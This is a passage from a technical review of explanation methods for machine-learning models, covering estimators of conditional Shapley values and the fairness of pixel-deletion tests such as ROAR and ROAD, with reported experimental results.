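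This takes little compute, because one covariance matrix yields every conditional distribution. But few real tables are jointly normal. If pregnancy is coded as 1 and its absence as 0 in the earlier table of 1,000 men and 1,000 women with 100 pregnancies, this estimator draws a man's pregnancy value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.21. Half the draws are negative, and practically none is exactly 0 or 1. A poor conditional model therefore brings back the unrealistic inputs that conditional filling is supposed to avoid.

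The copula estimator converts each feature to a normal scale, draws samples, and converts them back. Borgonovo and colleagues' method for permutation importance does the same and makes the same assumption about how features depend on each other.

### Sampling from similar rows

Aas and colleagues also developed an empirical estimator that assumes no particular shape for the distribution. For each coalition it works as follows:

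1. Measure the distance $D_i$ between the case and each training row $i$, using only the known features and allowing for their spread and correlation.
2. Give each row the weight $w_i=\exp(-D_i^2/2\sigma^2)$.
3. Keep the rows with the largest weights, for example enough of them to make up 90% of the total.
4. Combine the absent features of each kept row with the known values of the case, run the model, and take the weighted average of the outputs.

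Step 4 still creates spliced inputs, but the two rows are similar in the features that matter for the splice. The bandwidth $\sigma$ controls how similar they are. With a small $\sigma$, the estimate relies on a few close rows and is noisy. A larger $\sigma$ includes less similar rows, and the method approaches marginal filling as $\sigma$ grows. Aas and colleagues chose $\sigma$ with a statistical criterion that balances fit against flexibility. Doing this for every coalition and every case is slow, so they also tried using one $\sigma$ for all coalitions of the same size, and a fixed value of 0.1.

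The number of close neighbours falls quickly as the coalition grows. If there are 2,000 rows of independent normal features with variance 1, $\sigma$ is 0.1, and every feature of the case is at its average value, the weights for one known feature add up to about 200, equivalent to 200 perfect matches. With three known features they add up to about ten, and with six to about 0.4. The software still returns a weighted average, but the nearest few rows dominate it. Unusual cases have even fewer close neighbours. If the case is three standard deviations from the average on a single known feature, the weights add up to only about two.

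This fits the experiments of Aas and colleagues, in which the empirical estimator worked very well for small coalitions and the Gaussian and copula estimators beat it for larger ones. They therefore combined the two approaches, using similar rows for coalitions of up to three features and a fitted distribution for the rest.

### How accurate the samplers were

Nobody knows the true conditional distributions of real data, so Aas and colleagues tested their estimators on simulated data, where they could calculate the right answer. They generated 2,000 training rows, fitted a model, explained 100 new predictions, and repeated this ten times. With three features, marginal filling was accurate as long as the features were independent. In the simplest experiment, a linear model with normal features, every conditional estimator was more accurate than marginal filling once the correlation passed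 0.05. The Gaussian estimator generally did best when the features were normal, and the empirical one did best when the data formed two clusters.

A harder test used ten features with skewed, heavy-tailed distributions and a model made of boosted decision trees. The average absolute errors in the attributions were:

| Estimator | Error |
|---|---|
| Marginal filling (Kernel SHAP) | 1.182 |
| Tree SHAP | 1.181 |
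| Copula | 0.526 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 |
| Empirical, $\sigma=0.1$ | 0.307 |
| Empirical for small coalitions, copula for the rest | 0.236 |
| Empirical for small coalitions, Gaussian for the rest | 0.199 |

With a fixed $\sigma$, the combined estimator takes about as long as ordinary Kernel SHAP, so the gain costs little.

"Error" here means distance from the exact conditional values, which marginal filling does not try to estimate. In another of the ten-feature simulations, the outcome is the sum of nine features, the tenth has no effect, and all pairs have the same correlation. Consider the case where that correlation is 0.9, the model has learned the sum exactly, and every feature is one standard deviation above average. By this report's calculation, the exact conditional value is 0.90 for each of the nine features the model uses and 0.87 for the tenth. A method that gave the tenth feature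 zero would count as wrong by 0.87, even though the model does not use that feature.

Better estimators cannot change this, because it follows from the definition. Aas and colleagues suggest grouping correlated features and reporting the sum of each group's attributions. If all ten features formed one group, its total would be 9 under either kind of filling.

Grouping doesn't always settle the disagreement, though. Aas and colleagues tried it on a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts, which they sorted into 12 groups. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under the combined estimator lowered it most under marginal filling. They trust the combined estimator more because of the simulations, but the true values for that customer are unknown.

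### Training networks to do the filling

Similar rows are hard to find in high-dimensional data such as images, so Frye and colleagues trained neural networks instead. One of their methods uses a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses a row into a few hidden numbers and a decoder network turns them back into a row. They added a third network that learns to produce, from the known features alone, the hidden numbers the encoder would produce from the whole row. To evaluate a coalition, the software draws hidden numbers from this third network, decodes them into complete rows and averages the model's outputs on those rows. Once trained, the networks can be used for every coalition and for any model that uses the same data.

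Yeh and colleagues criticize this method because the decoder generates all the features, including the known ones, and nothing forces it to reproduce the known values. If age is in the coalition and its value is 70, the decoder might still return a row with an age of 67.

The other method skips the filling and estimates the average directly. It relies on the fact that the average of a quantity is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. Frye and colleagues train a second model $g$, the surrogate, to predict the output $f(x)$ from a row with some features hidden:

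$$\min_g\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\big[(f(x)-g(x_S))^2\big]$$

The surrogate $g$ is trained with hidden features replaced by $-1$, a value that never occurs in the data, and with coalitions $S$ drawn using the probabilities in the Shapley formula. The best possible $g(x_S)$ is the average of $f$ over rows that share the known values, which is the conditional value function. One run of $g$ replaces many runs of $f$, and in the reported experiments the surrogate needed about ten times fewer model evaluations than the autoencoder for the same precision. However, each new model needs a new surrogate.

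Frye and colleagues measured the same squared error on held-out data, with these results:

| Data set | Marginal filling | Autoencoder | Surrogate | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug survey | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | unknown |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | unknown |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | unknown |

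Even a perfect method has some error, because the known features don't fully determine the prediction. The drug survey is the only data set where this minimum error is known, since its ten yes/no features allow exact matches. Subtracting the minimum from a method's error gives the average squared error in its coalition values. Taking square roots gives a typical error of about 14 percentage points for marginal filling, 10 for the autoencoder and 2 for the surrogate, so the autoencoder removed only part of the error even on this small table.

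On the digits, Frye and colleagues found that marginal attributions came mainly from very large coalitions, because with fewer known pixels the spliced image was a jumble that the model classified poorly. The conditional attributions were more concentrated and followed the pen strokes. They look more sensible, but nobody knows the correct attribution for a pixel, so this is weaker evidence than the results in the table.

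### When a low error hides a wrong attribution

Yeh and colleagues prove that the function minimising the surrogate's squared error on a finite training set is the average of $f$ over the training rows that match the known values exactly. If every value in the case is unique, all the features get equal credit whatever the model does, as in Sundararajan and Najmi's example of the rare row $(5,5)$. A large enough network trained for long enough would reach this useless answer.

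In practice, researchers keep the network well short of memorising single rows. Frye and colleagues chose its size and learning rate by the error on separate validation data, where memorisation doesn't help. The result for the drug survey shows that this can work, but it is weaker evidence for a table of continuous measurements, because the drug data have many exact matches to learn from.

The squared error is also a weak check on the attribution for any single feature. In their census experiment, Yeh and colleagues tested the surrogate method by altering the surrogate but not the income model. The conditional attribution for sex fell by more than half, while the error on validation data barely changed, from 0.0278 to 0.0277.

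### Foundation models for tables

An earlier comparison found that a separate model for each coalition tends to be more accurate than a single surrogate for all of them. Until recently, training thousands of large neural networks for this purpose took too much computation to be practical. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, which extends that comparison, avoids this training by using TabPFN, a network pretrained on more than 100 million artificial data sets. TabPFN takes a table of examples and some new rows as input and predicts the outcomes of the new rows in a single pass, with no further training. For each coalition, TabPFN receives only the columns in that coalition, with the output $f(x)$ of the model being explained as the outcome to predict.

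They also tried single-surrogate versions that mark absent features as missing. One gives TabPFN a table of up to 50,000 rows, with a separate block of rows for each coalition. With eight features there are 254 coalitions to estimate, so each gets about 197 rows. Using a separate table for each coalition size raises the minimum to about 714 rows per coalition.

The simulation had eight normally distributed features with varying correlation, 1,000 training rows and a smooth model with interactions between features. TabPFN outperformed the autoencoder and other generative methods when the correlation between neighbouring features was 0.5 or 0.9. Estimators that assume a normal or similar distribution did better still, but that assumption was true of the simulated data. They did notably worse when the data followed a different distribution.

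Across the whole study, which also covered five real data sets, TabPFN gave the best results in most cases. It was slightly worse than tree-based estimators when the explained model was not smooth, but it took a fraction of the time. The study used small numbers of features so that it could evaluate every coalition. With 20 features, the version with one prediction task per coalition would need over a million passes through the network.

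### Limiting where the model is queried

Other researchers have tried to keep the interventions of marginal Shapley values while discarding or discounting the unrealistic inputs. Taufiq and colleagues agree with Janzing and colleagues that treating a feature as known should mean setting it, but they want to ignore what the model does outside a region $\mathcal Z$ that contains the realistic inputs. Their value function, ManifoldShap, is

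$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S),\ X\in\mathcal Z\big]$$

When only the model's inputs are set, this amounts to making spliced inputs as for marginal SHAP, discarding those outside $\mathcal Z$ and averaging the model's output over the rest. This requires one classifier to identify realistic inputs, rather than $2^d$ conditional distributions. The region $\mathcal Z$ can be all points whose probability density exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, the smallest region that holds, say, 99.9% of the data, or the points accepted by a classifier trained on real and perturbed rows.

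Discarding impossible splices can leave very few samples. In the earlier example of ten pairs of identical features, a coalition with one member of each pair produces a possible input once in 1,024 tries on average.

Yeh and colleagues keep every splice but multiply the model's output by the probability density of the input. Their joint baseline value function takes absent values from a fixed baseline row $x'$:

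$$v(S)=f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})\;p(x_S,x'_{\bar S})$$

One method estimates the density $p$ by training a classifier to separate real rows from artificial ones and converting the classifier's output into a density. On a set of photographs from 50 classes, this took 74 seconds, while a conditional surrogate took 2,976 seconds.

A small example shows how these functions behave. Suppose two yes/no features agree in 90% of rows, so that $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ each have probability 0.45 and the two mixed combinations have probability 0.05 each. The case is $(1,1)$, the baseline for Yeh and colleagues' function is $(0,0)$, and the two models are again $f=x_1$ and $h=2x_1-x_2$. The attributions of $(x_1, x_2)$ are:

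| Value function | Model $f$ | Model $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (0.5, 0) | (1, −0.5) |
| Conditional | (0.3, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.1) |
| ManifoldShap, $\epsilon=0.04$ | (0.5, 0) | (1, −0.5) |
| ManifoldShap, $\epsilon=0.06$ | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Joint baseline | (0.25, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.15) |

With the lower threshold, ManifoldShap accepts the mixed combinations and gives the marginal value. With the higher one, it rejects them, cannot distinguish the two models, and gives half the credit to a feature that $f$ never uses. A small change in $\epsilon$ switches between these results, and the data don't determine which threshold is right.

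### Axioms kept and given up

ManifoldShap keeps linearity, so the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their attributions. The attributions also add up to the prediction minus the average prediction inside $\mathcal Z$. But Taufiq and colleagues can guarantee zero credit for unused features only if $\mathcal Z$ sets a separate range for each feature. A region that excludes pregnant men doesn't qualify, because the pregnancy values it allows depend on sex. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the kind of data ManifoldShap was designed for. Symmetry guarantees two features equal credit only if swapping them leaves the model, the data distribution and the region unchanged, and the case has the same value for both.

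Taufiq and colleagues defend losing the guarantee that unused features get zero attribution. If $\mathcal Z$ depends on a feature that $f$ doesn't use, then some other model uses that feature and still gives the same outputs as $f$ everywhere in $\mathcal Z$. They argue that a zero would mislead because the two models are indistinguishable there. In return, ManifoldShap gains a robustness guarantee. If two models differ by at most $\delta$ inside $\mathcal Z$, their coalition values differ by at most $\delta$, however much the models differ outside it.

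Yeh and colleagues prove that their value function is the only one that satisfies their own list of axioms, which includes linearity, symmetry, robustness and the weaker dummy axiom described in the previous section. However, its attributions add up to $f(x)\,p(x)-f(x')\,p(x')$ instead of the difference between the two predictions. In the table they sum to 0.45, although the predictions differ by 1.

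Taufiq and colleagues show how badly this can go. Let two features be independent and normal, and let the model be $f=\exp(x_1^2/2)$. Multiplying by the density cancels the part that depends on $x_1$:

$$f(x)\,p(x)=e^{x_1^2/2}\cdot\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-(x_1^2+x_2^2)/2}=\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-x_2^2/2}$$

All the credit goes to $x_2$, which the model doesn't use. Because the features are independent, marginal SHAP would create no unrealistic feature combinations and would give the right answer.

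### Tests of the two compromises

Taufiq and colleagues tested both ideas on their earlier example, where the true function is $x_1$. When the function was changed in regions away from the data, marginal values gave $x_2$ the larger attribution in over half the cases, while ManifoldShap did so in only about 10%. For the unchanged function, the error rates were 4% for ManifoldShap, about 20% for a version of the joint baseline function that averages over many baselines, and over 30% for conditional values.

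Taufiq and colleagues also used records of 6,172 defendants in Florida. They built a classifier that relied only on race for realistic inputs and on two made-up columns, correlated with race, for all others. Under marginal, conditional and joint baseline values, a made-up column ranked first for more defendants than race did. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and gave the made-up columns exactly zero. However, they used the same region to build the deceptive classifier and in their value function. An auditor wouldn't know where a model changes its behaviour and would have to estimate the region separately.

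On the census data, the joint baseline attribution for sex barely moved when Yeh and colleagues altered the network to hide its dependence on sex. Their test on photographs was less favourable. They removed pixels in order of attribution and averaged the model's output as they went, so a lower score means a better ranking. For the output multiplied by density, the joint baseline ranking scored 0.207 and the ordinary baseline ranking 0.27. For the output alone, the joint baseline ranking did worse, scoring 0.549 against 0.504. Joint baseline attributions reflect both the model's prediction and how typical the image is, so someone who only wants to explain the prediction is better off without the density.

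Ghalebikesabi and colleagues restrict the calculation differently with Neighbourhood SHAP, which is meant to explain the model's behaviour near the case instead of over the whole data set. Taufiq and colleagues note that the method was robust in experiments to changes to the model away from the data, but that it isn't designed to measure each input's causal contribution. Like the empirical estimator, it needs enough data near the case.

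### Confidence intervals

All these estimators return a number without a margin of error. Gnasso supplies one for a global score that measures how well the features predict the model's output. With $v(S;X)$ as the conditional value function for a random row $X$, the worth of a coalition is

$$V(S)=-\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-v(S;X))^2\big]$$

The importance of a feature is its Shapley value in this game. The importances add up to the variance of the model's output.

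Gnasso splits the data into three parts, fits a copula on two and scores the rows in the third, repeating this until each part has been scored. For each row, he samples 30 feature orders and draws 20 sets of values for the absent features in each coalition. He splits the draws into two halves, computes an error from each and multiplies the two errors. The noise in the halves is independent, so it cancels on average. Squaring the error of the average of all 20 draws would overstate the squared error, because noise in the average adds to the square. The importance is the mean score over all rows, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side.

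His basic simulation used 500 rows, five normal features and a linear model with coefficients 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0, whose squares are the true importances. Over 100 repetitions, the intervals contained the true value 91% to 96% of the time, depending on the feature, which is consistent with the intended 95%. Because the features are independent, conditional and marginal filling coincide and the copula has almost no dependence to model. The simulation therefore tests the standard errors well but is only a weak test of the conditional model.

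With dependent features, the guarantee holds only if the estimated copula approaches the true one quickly enough as the data grow. If the fitted family can't represent the true dependence, the interval centres on the wrong number, and more data only make it narrower. Gnasso proves that this bias is at most a constant times the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The theory also assumes continuous features, so it doesn't cover features such as sex and pregnancy.

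The intervals apply only to importance across a whole data set. Gnasso explains that using the same approach for a single person's attributions would need extra smoothing around that person's feature values, and that the intervals would tend to be too narrow in samples of realistic size.

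## Does retraining make deletion tests of explanations fair?

A deletion test removes the pixels or words that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the model's accuracy falls. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes such tests as the most popular way to compare attribution methods for images.

Deleting pixels from a picture makes it an off-manifold input, so accuracy can fall either because the deletion removed information the model needed or because the model responds badly to damaged pictures, whichever pixels are missing.

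*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018; not the Hooker of Hooker and Mentch) proposed training a new model on pictures with regions deleted, to separate the effect of lost information from the effect of unfamiliar input. Retraining largely removes the unfamiliarity. But the test then measures a different model, and later work found that the scores depend heavily on the shape of the deleted region.

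### How much of the fall comes from unfamiliar input

Hooker and colleagues measured how much unfamiliar inputs reduce accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, classified 76.68% of the intact test photographs correctly, but only 0.5% of the damaged ones. A network of the same design, trained from scratch on photographs with the same kind of damage, classified 63.53% of the damaged ones correctly. So the missing pixels accounted for about 13 percentage points of the fall, and unfamiliarity accounted for the other 63.

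The remaining pixels give a network so much information because neighbouring pixels are similar. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Rong and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 between adjacent pixels. A random tenth of a 224-by-224 photograph is about 5,000 pixels, as many as in an intact 71-by-71 picture.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16-by-16-pixel squares of ImageNet photographs and gave the results to a ResNet-50. Its predictions drifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It classified one photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were black. Once a quarter of a picture was black, the predictions had little to do with the original object. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias, because the network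 reacts to the black squares as if they were part of the scene.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues named their test ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It works as follows:

1. Train a network on the original pictures. Use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every picture in both the training set and the test set.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10% of the pixels in each picture with the average colour. Make further copies of the data with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
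3. For each copy, train a new network of the same design from random starting weights, and measure its accuracy on the test pictures with the same share replaced. Repeat this five times and average.
4. Do the same with pixels chosen at random.

Lower accuracy indicates a better explanation, and a useful explanation should reduce accuracy by more than random deletion does. As a second control, Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels with a Sobel filter, which finds sharp edges without using the network.

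Besides ImageNet, they used Birdsnap, which has 47,386 training photographs of birds, and Food-101, which has 75,750 of dishes. They tested three basic methods. The gradient measures how fast the network's output changes as a pixel changes. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a black image to the actual one. Guided Backprop traces the output back through the network and discards negative signals. They also tried three ways of combining 15 maps, each made from a noisy copy of the image. SmoothGrad averages the maps, SmoothGrad-Squared squares them before averaging, and VarGrad takes their variance.

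These are the accuracies, in percent, after deleting 90% of the pixels and retraining:

| Ranking of the pixels | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
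| SmoothGrad-Squared of gradients | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad of gradients | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

All three basic methods did worse than random deletion. Hooker and colleagues write that this held at every deletion level, but in their figures Guided Backprop did slightly better than random deletion at 10% on all three data sets. Plain SmoothGrad did no better than the basic methods, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat random deletion by a wide margin.

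They also ran the test in reverse, keeping the highest-ranked pixels and deleting the rest, and the methods that had done best lost their advantage. With only the top 10% of pixels left, SmoothGrad-Squared of gradients gave 63.25% accuracy on ImageNet, against 63.60% for a random 10%. Hooker and colleagues concluded that the reversed test discriminates poorly between methods. Another possible reason for the lost advantage is that random pixels are scattered across the whole picture, whereas pixels that a method ranks highly tend to cluster.

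### The retrained model is not the one being explained

Hooker and colleagues recognise that the network they test is not the one that produced the explanation. They argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original network.

Deletion tests with retraining can give a correct explanation a poor score if the original network ignored useful information. Suppose a network detects pneumonia from a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray and doesn't use the lungs. A correct explanation highlights the label. After someone deletes the label and retrains, the new network learns to use the lungs, and accuracy may barely fall. An explanation that wrongly highlights the lungs could score better. This is a serious weakness because finding networks that rely on the wrong thing is one of the main reasons to use explanations.

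The artificial example that Hooker and colleagues use to defend retraining has a related problem. Only four of its 16 features carry signal about the label, and all 16 share a much larger noise term. They fitted a linear model and deleted features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that carry no signal. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so a terrible ranking scored well. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 features without signal, 75% of the total, were gone.

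But the linear model does use the other 12 features. They let it estimate the shared noise and subtract it. A smaller version makes this easy to see. Let $z$ and $\eta$ be independent normal variables with variance 1, let the label be the sign of $z$, and let

$$x_1=z+10\eta,\qquad x_2=10\eta,\qquad x_3=10\eta$$

where each feature also has a tiny error of its own. The best linear model is close to $x_1-\tfrac12(x_2+x_3)$, because averaging the two copies reduces their errors. If someone sets $x_3$ to zero, the output becomes $z+5\eta$, and its sign is right only 56% of the time. A retrained model uses $x_1-x_2$ and is almost always right.

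ROAR therefore rates $x_3$ as unimportant, while a deletion test without retraining rates it as very important. Both results are correct, but they measure different things. A retrained model can predict just as well without $x_3$ because $x_2$ contains the same information, but the original model relies on $x_3$.

### Redundant features and the cost of retraining

Retraining also hides correct rankings when features are redundant, because a model refitted without one of two identical columns is just as accurate. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy is gone, so they test at several deletion levels, expecting a sudden drop when the last copy is removed.

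They add that ROAR is unsuitable for models that ignore some of their inputs, such as very small decision trees. For these models, one would have to recompute the explanations after every round of retraining.

Retraining takes considerable computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 modified data sets for the two versions of their test and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs. On CIFAR-10, a much smaller data set, Rong and colleagues needed 65 minutes to evaluate one explanation method with retraining and 18 seconds without it.

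### The shape of the hole reveals the class

Rong and colleagues give an example of how a good explanation can get a bad score. The task is to classify whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explanation marks the object, and the test deletes it. The retrained network can still classify every picture correctly from the position of the hole, so its accuracy need not fall.

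They describe the effect with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that records which pixels are missing, and $x'$ the damaged picture after someone has filled the hole. Then

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is what the picture adds once the mask is known, which is the part the test should measure. The second is what the mask reveals by itself, and the third is what the mask would still add for someone who already has the damaged picture. If the filler is a single flat colour, anyone can read the mask off the picture, so the third term is zero and doesn't offset the second.

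Rong and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 masks alone, with no pixel values, to find out how much a mask reveals. With masks from one explanation method, SmoothGrad of Integrated Gradients, a network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) reports an extreme case among methods that train one network to select the important pixels and a second to classify the picture from the selection. One such method, L2X, reached 96.0% accuracy on handwritten digits while keeping only one pixel per picture. No single pixel contains that much information about a digit. The first network had recognised the digit and encoded its answer in the position of the pixel it kept. Retraining doesn't reveal this, because a new network can learn the same code.

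### Filling the hole by interpolation

Rong and colleagues tried to make the hole harder to find. They assumed that each missing pixel is a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j}=\tfrac16\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours})+\tfrac1{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

Interpolation fills each missing pixel with an average of its neighbours. Where several neighbouring pixels are missing, their values depend on each other, so a computer solves the equations together. Adding a little random noise keeps a network from recognising the exact averages. When Rong and colleagues trained a network to spot the filled pixels, it made almost no errors with a flat colour and many more with interpolation.

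One study tested eight explanation methods on CIFAR-10 by deleting pixels in two orders, most important first and least important first. A good method should do well in both. When the deleted pixels were replaced with a flat colour and the model was retrained, the correlation between the two rankings of methods was −0.01, so which methods looked good depended on the order of deletion. Replacing the pixels by interpolation instead raised the correlation to 0.61.

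Retraining also made much less difference with interpolation. The rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 with a flat colour. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining and called the method ROAD, for "remove and debias". It took 33 seconds per explanation method, less than 1% of the time for ROAR. Because ROAD tests the original network, it also avoids the objection that the test measures a different model.

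The choice of filler for deleted pixels can reverse a method's ranking. Rong and colleagues compared four variants of Integrated Gradients by deleting the most important pixels first and retraining. The SmoothGrad variant ranked last when the filler was a flat colour and first when it was interpolated. In 2018, Hooker and colleagues had found Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad worse than random deletion. Sarpong and Commey observe more generally that evaluations on the same benchmarks give incompatible results about which method is most faithful.

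Agreement between two versions of a test doesn't prove that either is right, because both use the same masks and filler. Interpolation works best for scattered pixels. If an explanation marks a whole object, interpolation fills a large area with a smooth gradient, which real photographs seldom contain.

### Blurred explanations score better

Song, Cha and Seo (2026) showed in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that blurring a finished attribution map can improve its ROAR score. They blurred maps either with a Gaussian filter or by replacing each value with the largest value in the 3-by-3 square around it. Neither operation uses the model or the image, so by the data processing inequality, the blurred map can't contain more information about the model than the original.

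Their experiments covered three data sets: CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and CUB-200 (birds). With nine maps, including a few controls, and deletion levels of 10%, 30% and 50%, that makes 81 comparisons for each filter. The table shows how often blurring lowered the average accuracy, which counts as a better score:

| Test | Largest value nearby | Gaussian filter |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
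| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

ROAD's interpolation therefore doesn't solve this problem. Some of the differences are small, and the results for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse, are inconclusive.

Blurring makes the deleted pixels clump together. Song and colleagues measured this clumping by the mask's total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring values, which is low for blurry masks. Across the unblurred methods, total variation accounted for 82% to 85% of the variation in ROAR accuracy on CIFAR-10, 90% to 95% on SVHN and 90% to 92% on CUB-200.

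A comparison between two kinds of random deletion shows why clumping matters. Song and colleagues deleted either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle of the same area from the CUB-200 photographs, and then retrained. The accuracies in percent were:

| Share deleted | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 75.6 | 72.7 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 62.0 |
| One rectangle | 65.9 | 43.8 | 28.2 | 17.1 | 5.3 |

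The rectangle would look like an excellent explanation compared with the scattered pixels, even though neither deletion uses any information about the model, because a network can guess a missing pixel from its neighbours but not a bird's missing head.

This casts doubt on the 2018 results, since Hooker and colleagues compared every method with scattered pixels. They noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread more widely over the image. Shape probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though. On Birdsnap, deleting the top 10% of pixels ranked by SmoothGrad-Squared of Guided Backprop lowered accuracy 21 points more than scattered deletion did. On CUB-200, deleting a random rectangle covering 10% of the image lowered it only 10 points more, though the comparison is rough because the data sets differ. A random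 rectangle of the same size would have been a better control than scattered pixels.

Song and colleagues also show this with a small example. Two features are independent coin flips, and the label equals the first. An explanation ranks one feature higher, and which one depends on the model. If each ranks higher half the time, a model retrained after deleting the higher-ranked feature can reach 75% accuracy. Replacing both scores with their sum, then subtracting a little from the second, makes the first feature always rank higher, whatever the model does. Deleting it leaves only the irrelevant feature, so accuracy drops to 50%. The new ranking contains no information about the model, yet it gets the best possible score.

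The theorem alone doesn't show that blurring made the real explanations worse. A noisy map can contain all the information about which region matters and still rank individual pixels badly, and averaging neighbouring values may remove some of the noise. The experiments show that a better ROAR score is weak evidence of a better explanation. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the total variation of the masks alongside the scores.

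### One model trained on random masks

Jethani and colleagues proposed a different remedy for the leak. Their test, EVAL-X, trains a single evaluator network $q$ to predict the label from pictures with randomly hidden pixels:

$$\max_q\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log q(y\mid x\text{ with mask }r)\big]$$

During training, the mask $r$ keeps each pixel with probability one half, regardless of the image, so the evaluator can't learn to infer the class from which pixels are missing. The evaluator is similar to the surrogate that Frye and colleagues use for conditional Shapley values, but it predicts the true label instead of the model's output. It therefore tests whether the selected pixels are informative, not whether the original model uses them.

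The evaluator revealed the one-pixel code on handwritten digits, where L2X's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, about chance level. Two other methods that train the selector and classifier together fell from about 93% to 50% and 57%. REAL-X, a method by Jethani and colleagues that trains its classifier on random masks, fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%.

They ran the same comparison on chest X-rays, where the task was to recognise an enlarged heart. The three jointly trained methods scored between 51.7% and 54.0% on the evaluator. Guessing would score about 50%, because half the X-rays showed the condition. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods' selections for 50 X-rays, shown in no fixed order. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method 2.29.

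The evaluator can still be given unfamiliar inputs, because the random masks used in training all keep a similar number of pixels. A digit picture has 784 pixels, and a mask that keeps each with probability one half keeps 392 on average, with a standard deviation of 14. Training practically never includes a mask that keeps fewer than 300 pixels, let alone one that keeps a single pixel. So the evaluator's 11.4% for L2X is an extrapolation, although the conclusion is surely right in this case. Jethani and colleagues found that the evaluator performed similarly to separate models trained for each subset of features, but that check is practical only with few features. Choosing the number of visible pixels at random before choosing the pixels would train the evaluator on masks of every size.

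### Networks that can skip part of a picture

A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 slides small filters across the picture, so it needs some value at every pixel. A vision transformer instead cuts the picture into square patches and processes them as a set, with a label for each patch's position. One can therefore delete a patch by leaving it out of the set, without filling in substitute pixels.

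Jain and colleagues compared a transformer and a ResNet on 10,000 ImageNet test photographs. When they removed patches at random or in order of importance, the transformer mostly kept its original prediction, and when the prediction changed, the new class was related to the original. The ResNet's prediction changed quickly, even when they removed the least relevant patches first.

The bias also affected LIME. Jain and colleagues computed LIME explanations of the ResNet with eight filler colours and compared the top-ranked patches for each pair of colours. The two sets of patches agreed hardly more than random selections would. The transformer's explanations don't depend on a filler colour.

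They then ran a deletion test on four explanations for each network: its own, one from a network of the same design with different starting weights, one from a network of the other design, and a random one. On the ResNet, all four changed the predictions at roughly the same rate, so the test couldn't distinguish a real explanation from a random one. On the transformer, the network's own explanation did best, and the random one had little effect.

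Retraining both networks on pictures with half the patches missing repaired the test for the ResNet but barely changed the results for the transformer. So retraining on random damage helps for convolutional networks. It also avoids ROAR's leak, because the missing patches don't depend on the class.

Transformers don't fully solve the problem. A network trained only on complete sets of patches isn't guaranteed to behave well on half a set, and these experiments show only that it did so on ImageNet. The method works for whole patches, not for single pixels. It also doesn't help someone whose model is a convolutional network already in use.

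### Staying close to real pictures

Another approach leaves the network unchanged and gives less weight to altered pictures that fit the original data badly. *Generating Perturbation-based Explanations with Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) does this by adding a module to RISE, occlusion and LIME that scores how well each altered picture fits. The modified methods did better than the unmodified versions in most of the paper's experiments, and the improvement for RISE was large. The paper also reports that a common faithfulness score is itself sensitive to unfamiliar pictures.

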